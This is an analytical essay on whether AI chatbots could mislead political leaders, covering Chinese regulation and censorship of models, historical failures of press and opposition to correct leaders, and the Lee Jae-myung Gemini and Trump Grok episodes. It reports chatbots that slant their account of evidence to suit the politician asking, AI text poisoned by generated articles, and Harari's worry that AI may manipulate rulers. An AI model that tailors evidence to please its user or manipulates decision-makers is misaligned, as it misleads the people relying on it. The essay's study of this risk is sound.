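AI may now be weakening the private channel. *Beware of "AI Dependence"*, published in the Quzhou Daily in September 2026, described officials in China who had gone from consulting AI to letting it write for them. They used it for research reports, replies to the public and even policy decisions, and information it had made up was beginning to appear in reports to superiors. A leader in Beijing has no easy way to tell a chatbot's account of what villagers think from a real one.

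### Chatbots inside the Chinese state

China's system is better at keeping foreigners from steering its officials. The government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and issued rules for generative AI that summer. Pan and Xu (2026) summarise the rules in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion or damages the nation's image. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In 2024, 238 services registered. Regulators also audit how models answer politically sensitive questions.

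Xi has told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to build a "self-controlled" system of AI software and hardware, according to Lingua Sinica. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) shows that his security minister is also concerned about hostile uses of AI. An American company would find it hard to slant the advice Chinese officials receive. Most elected leaders who consult a chatbot use a commercial product whose developer does not answer to them.

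The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by early March 72 provincial and city governments in China had deployed it, according to a Chinese think tank cited in Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025). Most early uses were modest. The city of Guiyang used it for a citizens' hotline and to help dispatch emergency services, and Beijing offered an "AI civil servant" that helps businesses fill in forms. But the party chief of Zhengzhou, a provincial capital, told senior officials to make full use of such models in decision-making, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025).

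In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the country's planning agency issued the national *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which encourage officials to use AI to predict market risks, simulate emergency plans and assess whether policies have worked. By August 2026 Guangdong province was supplying public employees with a set of AI tools, according to the People's Daily's *From "Able to Chat" to "Able to Get Things Done"* (2026). How much AI advice reaches Xi himself is not public.

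Chinese officials and experts have repeatedly warned against over-reliance on AI. In The Star's *Relying on AI carries risks, cybersecurity expert warns amid China's DeepSeek craze* (2025), Qi Xiangdong, a security executive who sits on a national advisory body, says users may come to depend too much on AI for decisions. Caixin's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports a similar warning from the country's most senior judge. The 2025 guidelines limit AI to a "supportive" role and recommend manual review and comparison of several models' answers.

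But the guidelines tell county governments to use models from the level of government above them instead of building their own. This saves money, but one mistake in a province's model can reach every county at once. Comparing several models helps less than it would elsewhere, because all of them must satisfy the same regulator.

### Does controlling the model protect the ruler?

To test how censorship affects the answers, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States, in 100 separate conversations each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that its censors had suppressed on social media. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer far more often than the American ones. BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie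 Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Wrong answers pose a greater risk of epistemic capture than refusals, because a leader whose assistant declines to answer knows that something is missing and can ask a person. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, though two of the Chinese models did about as well as the American ones. Some answers disputed the question and others omitted the main point. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Xi would not believe that, but a young aide drafting a briefing might believe a similar error about a less famous person.

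Pan and Xu considered explanations other than regulation for the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap mostly disappeared on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse. Asking in English instead of Chinese made less difference than the model's country of origin, which suggests that the language of the training text is not the whole cause. ChatGLM, released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused much less than its Chinese rivals. The models differ in many ways, though, and Pan and Xu say their study cannot prove that regulation caused the gap. The newest models they studied date from early 2025.

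A ruler who controls the developers could order an unfiltered version for his own office. That would remove the refusals, but it could not supply what the training text never contained. Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has more than 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million (Yang 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*). Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained the same kind of language software on each encyclopedia. The two versions learned very different associations for words such as "democracy", "freedom" and "collective action", even though no one had added a filter.

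Eddie Yang also tested whether a regime can solve this problem with more data. As Farrell describes it, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a real censorship model from a Chinese company. Software trained on such posts learns what people dare to write in public, so it is poor at recognising what they might say in a crisis. Adding more censored posts barely helped. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which the censors could not reach, improved accuracy significantly. Yang concludes in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the software gets worse as repression increases, especially during political crises.

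The experiment measured how well software finds forbidden posts, which is a different job from advising a ruler. But a chatbot would need the same missing information to tell a ruler how angry people are about housing. Data from abroad would only partly fill the gap, because Chinese speakers there face different problems and discuss them differently.

Automated censorship may also undo the selective tolerance in Lorentzen's model. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in whether they concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models refused significantly more often when the request concerned China. They were stricter about organising people, even in support of the government, than about criticism, and scholars have found the same pattern among China's human censors. But the models also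 refused some plain criticism. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the state gains information when it lets people complain, while a company gains nothing and risks punishment if it allows too much. If citizens increasingly ask chatbots to help them write complaints, fewer complaints may reach anyone in power.

Officials can also shape what the models contain. In the Hunan commentary *When People Ask AI, Officials Must First Understand It*, Liu Baiting (2026) urges local officials to question chatbots daily about their own area, report mistakes and supply official text in a form that machines can read. The advice is reasonable. In one case, about a dozen computer-generated articles led AI systems to recommend, within two hours, a smart bracelet that did not exist. Chatbots have also told tourists about ticket discounts that a local government had already abolished. But if every county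 follows this advice, a leader in Beijing who asks a chatbot how a county is doing will get an answer based largely on what the county's officials wrote. The false harvest figures reached Mao in the same way, but the chatbot's answer also appears to be impartial.

### Rulers who import their AI

Few autocracies can build a competitive model. A ruler who uses a foreign chatbot service depends on a company that can change its answers overnight and may be able to see his questions. He could download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work, and run it on his own computers. This would keep his questions private, but the model would still have any restrictions its developer trained into it. Liu and colleagues found the stricter treatment of China even in open-weight models.

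Chinese models refuse less when a question is about another country, so a Central Asian ruler who uses one might get franker answers about unrest at home than Xi would get about unrest in China. But the ruler would get worse answers about China, which may be his country's largest lender.

A dictator's AI may also learn from text that his own government controls. Yang notes that eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia, so AI trained in Russian relies heavily on websites under the Russian government's control. A language spoken mainly in one small dictatorship probably has even less independent writing online. The ruler can compare American and Chinese models, which is an advantage over officials who are allowed only approved ones. However, Fortune (2026) reports that content from Chinese state media has also reached the training data of Western models.

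The prime minister of a small democracy may well use the same foreign products, but local journalists and opposition politicians can publish the errors they find. The ruler of a small dictatorship has neither this protection nor Xi's power over developers, and seems the most exposed of the leaders considered so far.

### One centre that processes everything

Harari once thought that AI might turn dictators' centralised control of data from a handicap into a "decisive advantage". *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) describes dictatorship as a centralised way of processing data and democracy as a distributed one. Centralising used to be a handicap, as Soviet planners found. But machine learning improves with more data, so Harari argued that a government that collected a billion people's records in one database would have better algorithms than one that respected their privacy.

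The argument is most convincing for data that people cannot falsify. Harari's main example is genetics, and a state that forced everyone to hand over their DNA and medical records probably would learn more about disease. But people censor what they write and officials alter what they report, which is why Yang's extra Weibo posts helped so little. Much of the information a ruler needs to govern can be distorted in these ways.

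Central processing also leaves the ruler with a hard choice. Suppose software screens ten million people for 1,000 who are organising a revolt, catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police receive the names of 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. If they make the software less sensitive, they arrest fewer innocent people but miss more organisers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers cannot escape this trade-off and tend to swing between tightening and sudden loosening, as China has. In *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, Cowhig (2026) introduces a Chinese article on AI and corruption and makes a similar point about the party's own inspectors, that what the software finds depends on who controls the data and who decides what counts as suspicious.

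In 2018 Harari expected AI to "always obey its human masters", so a more powerful AI would make a dictator more powerful. In *Nexus*, he warns that the AI may manipulate the dictator instead. He still thinks AI could manage a whole country's information, and the two views are compatible. A central AI could make a dictatorship more efficient and also make its ruler easier to capture, because he would have more reason to rely on it. Rival spies and internal bulletins are expensive and often bring bad news. If the AI gives better answers on most days, the ruler may stop listening to them, and then nobody will warn him when it is wrong.

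## How well did press and opposition correct elected leaders before AI?

Before AI, the press and the opposition were best at correcting elected leaders on hunger at home and worst at correcting them on threats abroad. Some leaders took their countries to war over false claims even though they had rival sources of information.

### Famine

In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen observes that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He mainly compares China with India. China was in many ways doing better economically, but its government kept to the Great Leap Forward through three years of famine, with no opposition party, free newspaper or contested election to challenge it. India's last famine was in 1943, under British rule, although droughts continued after independence.

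Sen thinks famines are easy to prevent. A drought leaves the poorest people without wages, so a government can save them by offering paid work so they can buy food. It only has to learn of the hunger in time and have a reason to act. Newspapers report the hunger, and ministers who ignore it risk losing the next election. An official who falsely reports a normal harvest might deceive a minister for a few weeks, until a reporter photographs the queue outside a relief kitchen.

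Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, tests Sen's rule against hunger in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67 and objects that Sen relies partly on assumptions about what motivates politicians. Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today?* cites research by Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer, who found that several smaller droughts killed people in working democracies, but that famines kill fewer people where institutions are democratic. Economic growth also explains part of the decline in famine. Food Manufacturing's *Hunger Rises as Food Aid Falls* describes a comparison of countries that suddenly lost food aid, which supports Sen because hunger rose in the autocracies while the democracies kept their people fed.

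Sen's rule therefore still holds in a weaker form, in which democracies have fewer and smaller famines. But Sen calls famine the easiest case to analyse. Hungry people know they are hungry and can tell a reporter, who needs no secret documents to prove the minister wrong.

### Choosing wars

War is a harder test of a government's information, but the political scientists Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, argue that democracies do well at it too. They found that democracies have won more than three quarters of the wars they have fought since 1815, and they think one reason is that elected leaders start only the wars they expect to win. A prime minister who loses a war will probably lose office, while an autocrat can use repression to survive a defeat.

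*A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter, 2010) explains that an elected leader can also better estimate her chances of winning a war, because open debate improves the information that everyone has. Her generals are more likely to owe their rank to merit, and they can tell her that a plan is bad without risking punishment. On this view, an elected leader escapes the dictator's dilemma where it does the most damage.

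Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, counted the wars again and found that, leaving out draws, democracies won 23 of 28, or 82%. In a wider set of wars, the more democratic side won 36 of 51, or 71%. Desch doubts that democracy was the cause. The data treat the Second World War as a single democratic victory, although the democracies lost the Battle of France to an enemy of about equal strength and later won in Europe alongside the Soviet Union. In other wars the democracy was much stronger than its opponent. Desch cites a separate study in which the stronger side won nearly 71% of wars between states, so being stronger seems to predict victory about as well as being more democratic.

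Reiter and Stam left draws out of their main analysis, but Downes (2009) points out in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* that a leader who starts only winnable wars should avoid stalemates as well as defeats. Adding the three draws on Desch's list to the democracies' 28 wars cuts their success rate from 82% to 74%. Downes added draws to Reiter and Stam's data and treated countries that joined a war late as a separate group. Democracies still won somewhat more often than autocracies, but the gap was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could account for it.

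Reiter and Stam replied that Downes had lumped together two kinds of non-democracy. They argued that oligarchies do worst in war and autocracies do better, though not as well as democracies, so a curve fits the data better than a straight line. Downes tested the curve and found that it explained the results no better. In *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011), he also raises an objection more relevant to the press, that Reiter and Stam offer no evidence that public debate leads to better decisions about war. Their remaining argument is about honest generals, but some autocracies are also on good terms with their generals.

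Downes's main example is Lyndon Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War in 1965. Johnson's top officials knew it would lead to a long and costly stalemate. He went ahead partly because he believed pulling out would provoke a backlash and destroy his programme of social reform. Johnson was not a captured leader, since he knew the odds were poor. Fear of the voters, which restrains leaders in Reiter and Stam's theory, helped push him to escalate. He also kept the heads of the armed services out of crucial discussions and misrepresented their views to other officials, so even a leader with candid generals may prefer not to hear them.

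Opposition parties seem to restrain leaders most when the proposed enemy is another democracy. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (Democracy Action Lab, 2025), a research review, describes an argument by Benjamin Goldsmith and colleagues that leaders with strong political rivals hesitate over such wars because critics can easily attack the reasons for them. The reasons for fighting a dictator are easier to defend, and anyone who questions them can look like the dictator's friend, a problem that opponents of the Iraq war had from the start.

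### The Iraq war of 2003

From the summer of 2002, the administration of George W. Bush told Americans that Saddam Hussein would attack them at almost any risk to himself, was working with al-Qaeda, was close to having nuclear weapons, and already had chemical and biological ones. Almost none of this was true, and according to *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004), the information needed to refute nearly all of these claims was available before the war, both inside and outside the government.

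The intelligence was much less certain than the speeches. In October 2002 the American agencies judged in a joint estimate that Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked. The State Department's analysts did not believe Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for nuclear work. The Defense Intelligence Agency had no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical weapons, though Bush had stated as fact that Iraq had them. Shortly before Congress voted, the White House published part of the joint estimate but kept forty caveats and dissents secret. It released the dissents only in July 2003, after the invasion.

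In September 2002, Tony Blair's British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The Federation of American Scientists highlights the first-hand account of Brian Jones, a British intelligence analyst whose objections had no effect.

Whether the leaders had been deceived or were deceiving others is still disputed, and Iraq counts as epistemic capture only if they had been deceived. Kaufmann thinks officials already knew what policy they wanted and picked the intelligence that would sell it. He describes repeated visits and demands from senior figures, and a special Pentagon office that sent unverified reports directly to top officials. Some of the material came from Iraqi exiles who were paid by the American government and stood to gain from Hussein's fall. In July 2004, however, the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed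 groupthink. It found that most of the main judgments in the October estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports, and found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts into changing their conclusions about Iraq's weapons.

Pfiffner, in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq*, falls between the two. He thinks the administration tried to influence the agencies without fully succeeding, and notes that Bush never raised the question of whether to go to war at a formal meeting of his cabinet or National Security Council. Before inspectors returned in November 2002, many independent experts also thought Iraq probably had chemical or biological programmes. The leaders probably believed some of their claims and knew that others were weak. A leader who arranges to hear only the reports he likes can end up captured by them.

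Congress authorised the war in October 2002 by 296 votes to 133 in the House of Representatives and 77 to 23 in the Senate. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives had attended hearings on Iraq since July, and none had questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or his nuclear programme. The British House of Commons approved the invasion by 412 to 149 on 18 March 2003, two days before it began. An amendment stating that the government had not yet established the case for war won 217 votes, 139 of them from Blair's own Labour MPs. The Conservatives, the main opposition party, mostly voted with the government, and Blair would have lost if they had joined the rebels.

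Most American news organisations reported the administration's claims about Iraq with little checking. Kaufmann cites a count of the 393 sources that four television networks quoted on the subject over two weeks in early 2003. More than half were US officials. About 16 people, or 4%, were sceptical Americans, and only half of them had links to an expert or campaigning organisation.

Warren Strobel, Jonathan Landay and John Walcott of the Knight Ridder newspaper group did better. In October 2002 they reported that working-level analysts felt strong pressure from the Pentagon to distort the intelligence. A dozen other officials they interviewed agreed, and none disagreed. But Knight Ridder owned no newspaper in Washington or New York, which probably limited its influence on politicians.

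Corrections also reached the leaders directly. In early March 2003 Hans Blix, the UN's chief weapons inspector, reported that his teams had found no banned weapons in Iraq apart from some short-range missiles, and that they could finish their work within months. The International Atomic Energy Agency found no active nuclear programme. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that the agency's head was wrong.

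A British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot reported in 2016, thirteen years after the invasion of Iraq. It found that Tony Blair's government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty, and that people who should have challenged the intelligence had not.

### Why the debate failed

The theory of the "marketplace of ideas" holds that open debate weeds out bad arguments for war. Kaufmann argues that debate failed to do this before the Iraq War, partly because of the shock of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but mostly because of permanent features of American government.

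Only the White House can see all the intelligence, and it chooses what to release. Critics could say the public evidence was weak, but they could not quote classified dissents. Analysts who leaked risked retaliation, and far more leaks against the war came after the invasion than before it.

The presidency also has more standing on national security than any other American institution, whereas on taxes or health care a president competes with Congress, the courts, unions and churches. In a December 2002 poll, 52% of Americans said they would trust the administration over the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, and 36% said the reverse.

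The administration used this authority to shift the debate to whether Hussein might attack Americans. For years the question had been whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. Democratic senators who were content to contain a regional threat might well think differently if they believed Hussein was planning to bomb an American city, and the party split. Many prominent Democrats, particularly those running for president, preferred to criticise Bush for being too soft.

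With few leading Democrats objecting, reporters had hardly anyone prominent to quote. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett had described this pattern in 1990 and called it indexing. He argued that journalists tend to match the range of opinion in the news to the range they hear among officials. His test case was the *New York Times*'s coverage of American aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, where criticism in the paper faded once opposition in Congress did. If Bennett is right, the press and the opposition are not two separate checks on foreign policy, because most of the press stops objecting when the opposition does.

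Kaufmann concedes that a single case cannot show whether Iraq was an unusual failure or a typical one. Britain, a partial comparison, had a larger rebellion in the governing party, a third party that opposed the war, and national newspapers that campaigned against it. None of this changed Blair's mind, and the main opposition party's votes let him proceed.

### Whether politicians take correction

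Politicians also misjudge their own voters' opinions, even though they meet voters often and can lose their jobs by misreading them.

In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) surveyed 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014, asked them to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues, and compared their answers with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their voters were, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. An earlier version of the study (Broockman and Skovron 2013) covered nearly 2,000 candidates for state legislatures and found that conservatives were wrong by more than 20 percentage points on average. With an error that large, a politician can mistake a 40% minority for a 60% majority. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues later asked politicians in Belgium, Canada,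 Germany and Switzerland similar questions and found a similar bias, so the cause is not specific to American parties.

Washington Monthly reports that Broockman and Skovron surveyed politicians again and found no sign that campaigns or elections had corrected the politicians' misperceptions of public opinion. In two experiments summarised by PoliSciData, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited legislators' staff to look at accurate survey data on their constituents. Only 11% looked in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked were no more accurate afterwards. Politicians may assume that other people agree with them. Alex Furnas told the Niskanen Center that American political elites overestimated public support by about 12 points for policies they strongly favoured.

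Heads of government have better pollsters than candidates for a state legislature, and misjudging voters is different from misjudging a foreign army. But most of the staff in Kalla and Porter's experiments did not open the free, accurate figures on voters' opinions that they were offered.

Polarised politics gives leaders a further excuse for not listening, because an opposition that attacks almost every policy gives them little evidence about which ones are mistakes. Suppose a prime minister thinks there is a 30% chance that one of her policies is a mistake, and knows that the opposition would certainly attack it if it were. If the opposition also attacks one sound policy in five, its attack raises the chance of a mistake to 68%. If it attacks nine sound policies in ten, its attack raises the chance only to 32%.

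Criticism from a leader's own side is more informative than criticism from the opposition, because her allies have less to gain from attacking her. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from Blair's cabinet the day before the Commons voted on invading Iraq and told MPs that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense. Leaders can discount even their allies' criticism, and partisan media make that easier. Kaufmann argues that once news outlets divide by ideology, some friendly outlet will back almost any official claim, and hostile outlets lose their standing as neutral authorities.

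### Elections as a check on results

Voters rarely know what information a leader had when making a decision, but they can see how it turned out. A president who starts a war because of a false forecast and wins it will probably be popular, while one who acted on the best available advice and had bad luck may lose office. Elections are therefore a check on results, and they may come years after the mistake.

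Elections are an unreliable check even on results. Downes cites Hein Goemans's finding that losing a war does not make elected leaders more likely to lose office by regular means such as elections. After the invasion of Iraq, approval of Bush's handling of the war fell from 71% in March 2003 to between 41% and 46% in April 2004. In polls that spring, 57% of Americans still believed Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction. Kaufmann concludes that voters were reacting to casualties and continued fighting, and had barely changed their minds about the reasons for the war. Bush won re-election that November, four months after the Senate committee's report, and Blair won again in 2005.

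Leaders can also time their decisions around elections. In 1964 Johnson's planners hoped to put off any escalation in Vietnam until after the presidential election. According to *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam*, on the day he won by a landslide, senior officials began secret talks on how to prevent a South Vietnamese defeat.

### When correction worked

Elections do more good when leaders expect voters to see the damage and blame them for it, which is why Sen's argument works for famine. An Indian chief minister who ignored a drought could expect the hungry, their relatives and every rival politician to remember it, so he had a reason to look for bad news before others confronted him with it.

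Secrecy removes that pressure. Reiter admits that this is a dilemma for his theory, because surprise can help win a war, but secret planning skips the debate that is supposed to prevent foolish ones. He and Stam argue that when democracies act covertly, they behave more like other states and blunder into hopeless ventures. Reiter's example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. Covert operations are common. Downes cites a count of hundreds under Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy alone.

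Speed has a similar effect, since critics need time to find an error and publish it. They have no time to do so before an operation that depends on surprise, such as the American raid on Venezuela in 2026. But time is not enough. Bush's critics had about seven months between the start of his public campaign for war and the invasion of Iraq, and they did not prevent it.

They lacked an opposition party willing to use what they found. Kaufmann thinks that strong opposition to a foreign policy typically appears only after a major failure, as when Congress turned against the Vietnam War in 1973–75. Reiter looked at five wars fought by democracies, including Vietnam and Israel's wars of 1956, 1967 and 1982, and found that in each case the political opposition had approved of the decision to attack. He counts this in favour of his theory, because leaders were seeking consent. But it is a bad sign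 for correcting leaders, because the party with the strongest motive to find a flaw in the plan had already endorsed it.

Some reporters were able to find facts that contradicted the case for war in Iraq because officials had studied the same intelligence and reached a different conclusion. If a leader accepts a false claim from a chatbot in private, a reporter may have no such officials to call.

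## What has happened when elected leaders consulted chatbots?

Several elected leaders and ministers have said that they use chatbots, and reporters have exposed a few more cases. Usually the public did not see the question or the answer. In one of the two most detailed cases, South Korea's president published his chatbot's answer himself, and critics disputed it within hours. In the other, the US president asked a chatbot about a foreign military operation, and the public found out nine months after the operation ended.

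### South Korea: "I asked Gemini"

On 2 October 2026 South Korea abolished its prosecutors' office and divided the work between two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service. On 20 October the investigation agency's first head, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae-myung. Opposition parties objected that he should keep his distance because the agency might have to investigate the president, his party or his ministers. In the 25 years from 2000, the chief prosecutor never attended Cabinet and the head of the police attended only three times, according to a *Chosun Ilbo* report carried by the Chinese site Guancha (2026).

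The next morning Lee posted an answer from Google's chatbot on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answer, the law places both agencies under the president, and the claim that their heads should stay away from Cabinet was "sophistry". Lee added his own arguments in other posts, writing that the heads of the forest, fire and coast guard services also attend and that he would not direct the investigation of any particular case. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) gives the fullest English account.

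Opposition politicians and a newspaper then asked Gemini their own questions. By early afternoon the same day, Edaily's *Gemini Told Lee It Was "Sophistry", Then Na Kyung-won Asked* (2026) had reported that Na, a legislator from the main opposition People Power Party, received the opposite answer.

| Who asked | Subject of the question | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|
| President Lee | Whether the two agency heads may attend Cabinet | Objecting to it is "sophistry" that denies the president's legal authority |
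| Na Kyung-won | The same dispute | Using the president's authority to justify attendance could threaten the agencies' neutrality |
| Kim Jae-won, People Power Party | Whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agencies' neutrality | Attendance could make the agencies look less independent |
| Yoon Sang-hyun, People Power Party | The investigation agency head's attendance | Regular attendance is inappropriate |
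| *Chosun Ilbo* | Whether it is right to have the agency heads attend | It is uncommon, and in principle they are not among those who attend |

Na accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". The question was probably not the only cause of the answer, because chatbots generate text partly at random. Kim Dae-cheol (2026) asked Gemini about the agency heads' attendance several times for HuffPost Korea's *Lee Jae-myung Rebuts Criticism with a Gemini Answer* and got a different answer each time. Judging Na's charge properly would require Lee's exact wording and anything he had typed earlier in the conversation.

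The questions also differed in substance. Lee asked what the law allows, Kim Jae-won asked about public confidence, and the newspaper asked whether the practice was right. A careful lawyer might also have told Lee that he was free to invite the agency heads and told Kim that doing so would look bad, so the opposite answers do not prove that any of them was false. Lee's mistake was to use an answer about his legal powers to dismiss a complaint about independence. The *Segye Ilbo*, another daily, reported a related criticism, that Lee had relied on a private company's AI where a president would normally cite an official legal review.

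On 22 October the presidential office replied that the president had not asked an AI how to govern, Financial News reported. Sung Ki-hong, the senior secretary for public relations, told reporters that Lee "only checked facts on laws with the AI". This defence applies to the part of the post about which agencies the law places under the president, since anyone can look that up, but not to the word "sophistry", which is a judgment of his critics.

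Lee also said he had cited Gemini to show that the criticism defied basic logic and facts, not because he lacked the answer himself. He had been calling for the agency heads to attend since January, so Gemini did not give him the idea. He also knew it had limits, and in April he had told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that it sometimes misses the point of a question.

On this evidence, Lee was not captured by AI advice. He had a view, wanted support for it, and presented that support to the public as if it came from a neutral authority.

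The best corrections from Lee's critics came from sources other than Gemini. The *Chosun Ilbo* counted past Cabinet meetings. A civic group that usually sympathises with the governing party argued that the president's authority over the agencies did not justify seating their heads at Cabinet meetings, and it urged restraint. Voters could weigh all of this within days, but Lee did not change his mind. On 22 October he said that supervising state affairs was his right and duty, and that giving it up would violate the constitution.

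Much of the argument then moved to the chatbot. Jang Dong-hyeok, the People Power Party's leader, said he had asked Gemini about Lee's criminal trials, which the courts suspended when Lee became president, and that it answered "Of course they should resume". *Gemini Says to Resume Lee's Trials* (Kim Min-ji, iNews24, 2026) reports that Jang then accused Lee's ministers of watching only the president's mouth while the president watched only social media and AI. At the same party meeting, Kim Jae-won played a recording of Gemini's voice saying that AI cannot govern in a president's place (*Gemini at the Opposition's Leadership Meeting*, *Seoul Shinmun*, 2026). The jokes were good but added little information about whether the agency heads should attend.

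Lee Ki-in, who leads the small Reform Party, raised a more serious point in iNews24's *"Gemini Said So?" Confiscate Lee's Phone* (2026), asking whether the president's aides had disappeared and left him alone with a chat window. A captured leader would be in that position, but the president's post could not settle whether he was. It showed one conversation that he chose to publish, not how often he consults Gemini, on what subjects, or whether an official checks the answers.

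### Changing the politician

Na blamed the question, but a neutral question may not be enough to get impartial advice. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that studies automated decision-making, tested AI policy advice by changing which politician the advice was for. When the politician changed, the advice presented "the evidence" as supporting the opposite conclusion.

A chatbot that adjusts its account of the evidence to suit a politician is a more awkward problem for a government than one that simply flatters. A minister who reads "you are right" may suspect the chatbot of trying to please, but one who reads "the evidence supports a cap on rents" is more likely to think somebody has weighed the studies. If an aide to a rival who opposes the cap asks for the same briefing and reads that the evidence is against it, both politicians will go into the debate sure that research is on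 their side. The aides only mentioned whom the briefing was for, which is a normal thing to include in a request, and neither asked a leading question.

A test can show that such reversals happen, but not how often they occur in government offices. The average effect is probably smaller, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results with user profiles suggest. But a leader's staff can easily repeat AlgorithmWatch's test on their own briefings by asking for the same advice on behalf of the leader's main opponent and comparing the two versions. If the recommendation changes and the facts have not, the chatbot tailored the first version to the reader. The comparison will not reveal a mistake that appears in both versions.

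### United States: Grok and the capture of Maduro

In September 2026, reporters on Air Force One asked President Donald Trump about his use of AI. "I use AI. Yes, I do," he replied, but when they asked how, he said he did not want to tell them. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) contrasts his refusal with Lee's openness.

*What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile published on 1 October, describes a secret Oval Office meeting in December 2025 between Trump and Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok. Trump spent hours there asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. At the time he was ordering missile strikes on boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs from Venezuela, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro.

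In a passage reproduced in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), an official who was present said Grok had answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

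The account of the conversation comes from one unnamed official, and the account of Trump's reaction comes from unnamed officials. Nobody has published the questions or the answers. Someone in the room may have had reasons to make the president look dependent on Musk, or to make Grok look clever. A summary given months later cannot show how Trump worded his question, and the Korean case suggests that wording could matter a great deal. Later reports repeat TIME's account without adding a second witness.

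It is also uncertain whether the answer affected the decision. AFP's report in The Korea Times, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The United States had been sending warships to the Caribbean since August 2025, so Trump was considering force against Venezuela long before the meeting. He may have wanted reassurance about a decision he had nearly made, or he may just have been showing off the chatbot to its owner. TIME describes a forecast of public reaction, not a recommendation to attack. If the forecast had an effect, it most likely made a risky plan feel a little safer.

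### A correct forecast can raise trust too much

Grok's forecast seems to have been right, although House Democrats have attributed the celebrations to Venezuelan exiles in the United States. Almost any diplomat or journalist who covered the region would also have predicted that many people would be glad to see Maduro go, because he had stayed in power after an election that independent observers believed he had lost, and millions of Venezuelans had left the country.

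An easy question reveals little about the adviser who answers it. Suppose Trump thought Grok was equally likely to be a good or a poor judge of foreign politics. A good judge would answer this question correctly 95% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer raises the chance that Grok is a good judge from 50% to only

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

If the question had been hard enough that a good judge got it right 70% of the time and a poor one 20%, a correct answer would have raised the chance that the adviser was a good judge to 78%. A user who goes from "maybe" to "ingenious" after the easier question has reasoned wrongly, and the adviser did not need to deceive him.

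There were harder questions to ask, such as whether Venezuela's army would fight and who would govern the next day. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days, so much of the old government stayed in place. It is unknown whether Trump asked Grok about any of this. A State Department expert might have raised these questions unprompted, because an expert who hears a president ask "how will people react?" can guess what he is planning.

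The order of events also matters for epistemic capture. If Grok had been wrong, Trump would have found out from events in Caracas after the troops had gone in. Since it was right, he learned to trust it more, and it might be wrong on the next question. Critics could not point out how easy the question had been, because they did not know he had asked it.

### Congress asks for the prompts

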